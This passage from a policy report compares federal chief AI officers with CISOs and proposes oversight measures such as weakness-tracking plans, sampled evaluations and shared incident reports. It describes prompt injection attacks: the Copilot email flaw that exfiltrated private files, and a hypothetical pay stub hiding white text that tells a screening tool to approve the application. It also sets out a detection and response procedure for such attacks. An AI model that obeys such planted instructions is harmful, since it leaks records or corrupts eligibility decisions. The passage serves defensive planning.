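The seriousness of a model's error depends on how the model is used, just as CISA's four criteria for software flaws depend on context. The same flaw is more urgent on a public website than on an isolated test machine. An AI officer could similarly ask whether the public can trigger a model failure, whether it has already happened in real use, whether it can recur many times before a person notices, and how much harm it can do.

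Some model failures are also nearly as definite as software flaws. If a particular sentence in an email makes an assistant send out private files, anyone with the same product can reproduce the attack. Microsoft gave the 2025 Copilot flaw described earlier a standard vulnerability number, CVE-2025-32711, and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. A CISO could record that flaw like any other, although agencies had to trust Microsoft that the fix worked unless they tried the attack themselves.

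The two jobs are most alike in what they depend on. Both officers need to know what their agency is running, to hear from vendors about changes and failures, and to have a point at which someone can refuse to go ahead. CISOs have better arrangements for all three, but the 2016 survey shows that these still fail, for example when contractors withhold information or programs put their own work first.

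### What agencies could copy now

Agencies could adopt some of the CISO's arrangements for AI immediately. Others would need ways of measuring model behavior that don't exist yet.

| Arrangement | Could agencies copy it now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight as someone's primary duty | Yes | An agency head can assign it |
| A dated plan for fixing known weaknesses | Yes | It needs only a record and an owner |
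| Yearly outside evaluation | Yes, for a sample of uses | Inspectors can repeat an agency's tests |
| Central incident reports | Yes | Agencies need a common form and someone to read it |
| A list of known attacks, with deadlines | Partly | It works for attacks that others can reproduce |
| Automated monitoring across agencies | For model versions only | No tool can recognize a wrong answer in every job |
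| Deadlines for patching ordinary errors | No | A vendor may not be able to fix them or prove that it has |
| One government-wide error limit | No | An acceptable rate depends on the use |

The plan for fixing weaknesses is the easiest to start with because security staff already keep one for every system. An entry for the screening tool might record that it misreads a fifth of handwritten forms, that the contractor will try a new scanner by June, and that caseworkers will handle those forms until then. A new chief AI officer could read the plan to learn which weaknesses the previous officer knew about and what was being done about them.

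An outside evaluation would also take a manageable amount of staff time. Veterans Affairs had 90 deployed high-impact uses in April 2026. If its inspector general chose nine of them each year and graded 200 outputs from each, the grading would take 150 hours at five minutes per output. That sample could miss rare errors, but it would show whether the department's own test results were roughly right. The inspector general's 2026 review of chatbots shows that the office can do useful work on this subject.

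Central incident reports are valuable because many agencies can contribute to them. Suppose 24 agencies use the same model, and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular failure in a given month. The chance that at least one notices it that month is 1 − 0.9^24, or about 92%. An agency that hears from the other 23 would therefore learn about the failure much sooner than it would alone. Reports would need to name the model and its version so that other agencies could tell whether the warning applied to them.

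It is less clear who should run such a system. CISA has experience with reports and deadlines, but FISMA limits its orders to information security, so it probably couldn't order agencies to deal with invented facts. It is also short of staff and already has new AI mandates, according to PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026). OMB could add a reporting duty to its own memo and ask another body, such as CAISI or the General Services Administration, to collect the reports.

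Agencies could start automated monitoring by extending the tools that already list software on federal networks, so that they also record which model each program calls and when the version changes. These records wouldn't show whether the model behaves well, but an officer could use them to decide when to test again. They would also have saved time in February 2026, when agencies were searching for every system that used Claude.

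### Sharing the work on manipulated models

Attacks that manipulate a model are the clearest case for the two officers to work together, because FISMA covers much of the problem and the CISO already has staff and reporting channels for it. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant email private records to a stranger causes an unauthorized disclosure. The law is less clear when an applicant hides a sentence in a pay stub that makes the screening tool answer "likely eligible". The applicant was supposed to submit a pay stub and did not break into any system, but the CISO could still reasonably call this an improper modification of the agency's information.

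The chief AI officer and the CISO should agree before an attack on when manipulation of an AI tool counts as a security incident. The simplest rule is to count every successful manipulation. The CISO's reporting duties then apply from the start, and the response team can act without anyone having to debate definitions while the tool is running.

The two offices can divide the preparation according to what each knows. The CISO's staff can limit the tool's access to files and outgoing mail, protect its standing instructions from changes, and keep the logs. NIST's January outline covers only predictive AI, but it is useful here because it proposes matching known attacks on AI to particular security controls. The chief AI officer's staff can test how often the model follows planted instructions and repeat those tests after each update. They should share the results with the CISO, who may want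 to restrict access further if a new version follows planted instructions more often.

Suppose a caseworker notices that a pay stub contains white text on a white background telling the tool to approve the application. The CISO's team suspends the tool, searches the attachments to about 10,000 applications from the past three months for the same sentence, and finds it in 14. The chief AI officer's analyst then runs those 14 through an isolated copy of the tool, several times each, with and without the hidden text. The tool's answer changes in nine of them.

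Caseworkers should review those nine first, then the other five. They shouldn't assume guilt, since a paid form-filling service might have added the text without the applicants' knowledge. The analyst should also test several rewordings of the hidden sentence, because the CISO's search would miss any version with a few words changed. If the tool follows those too, the office should keep it away from applicants' attachments when it comes back into service.
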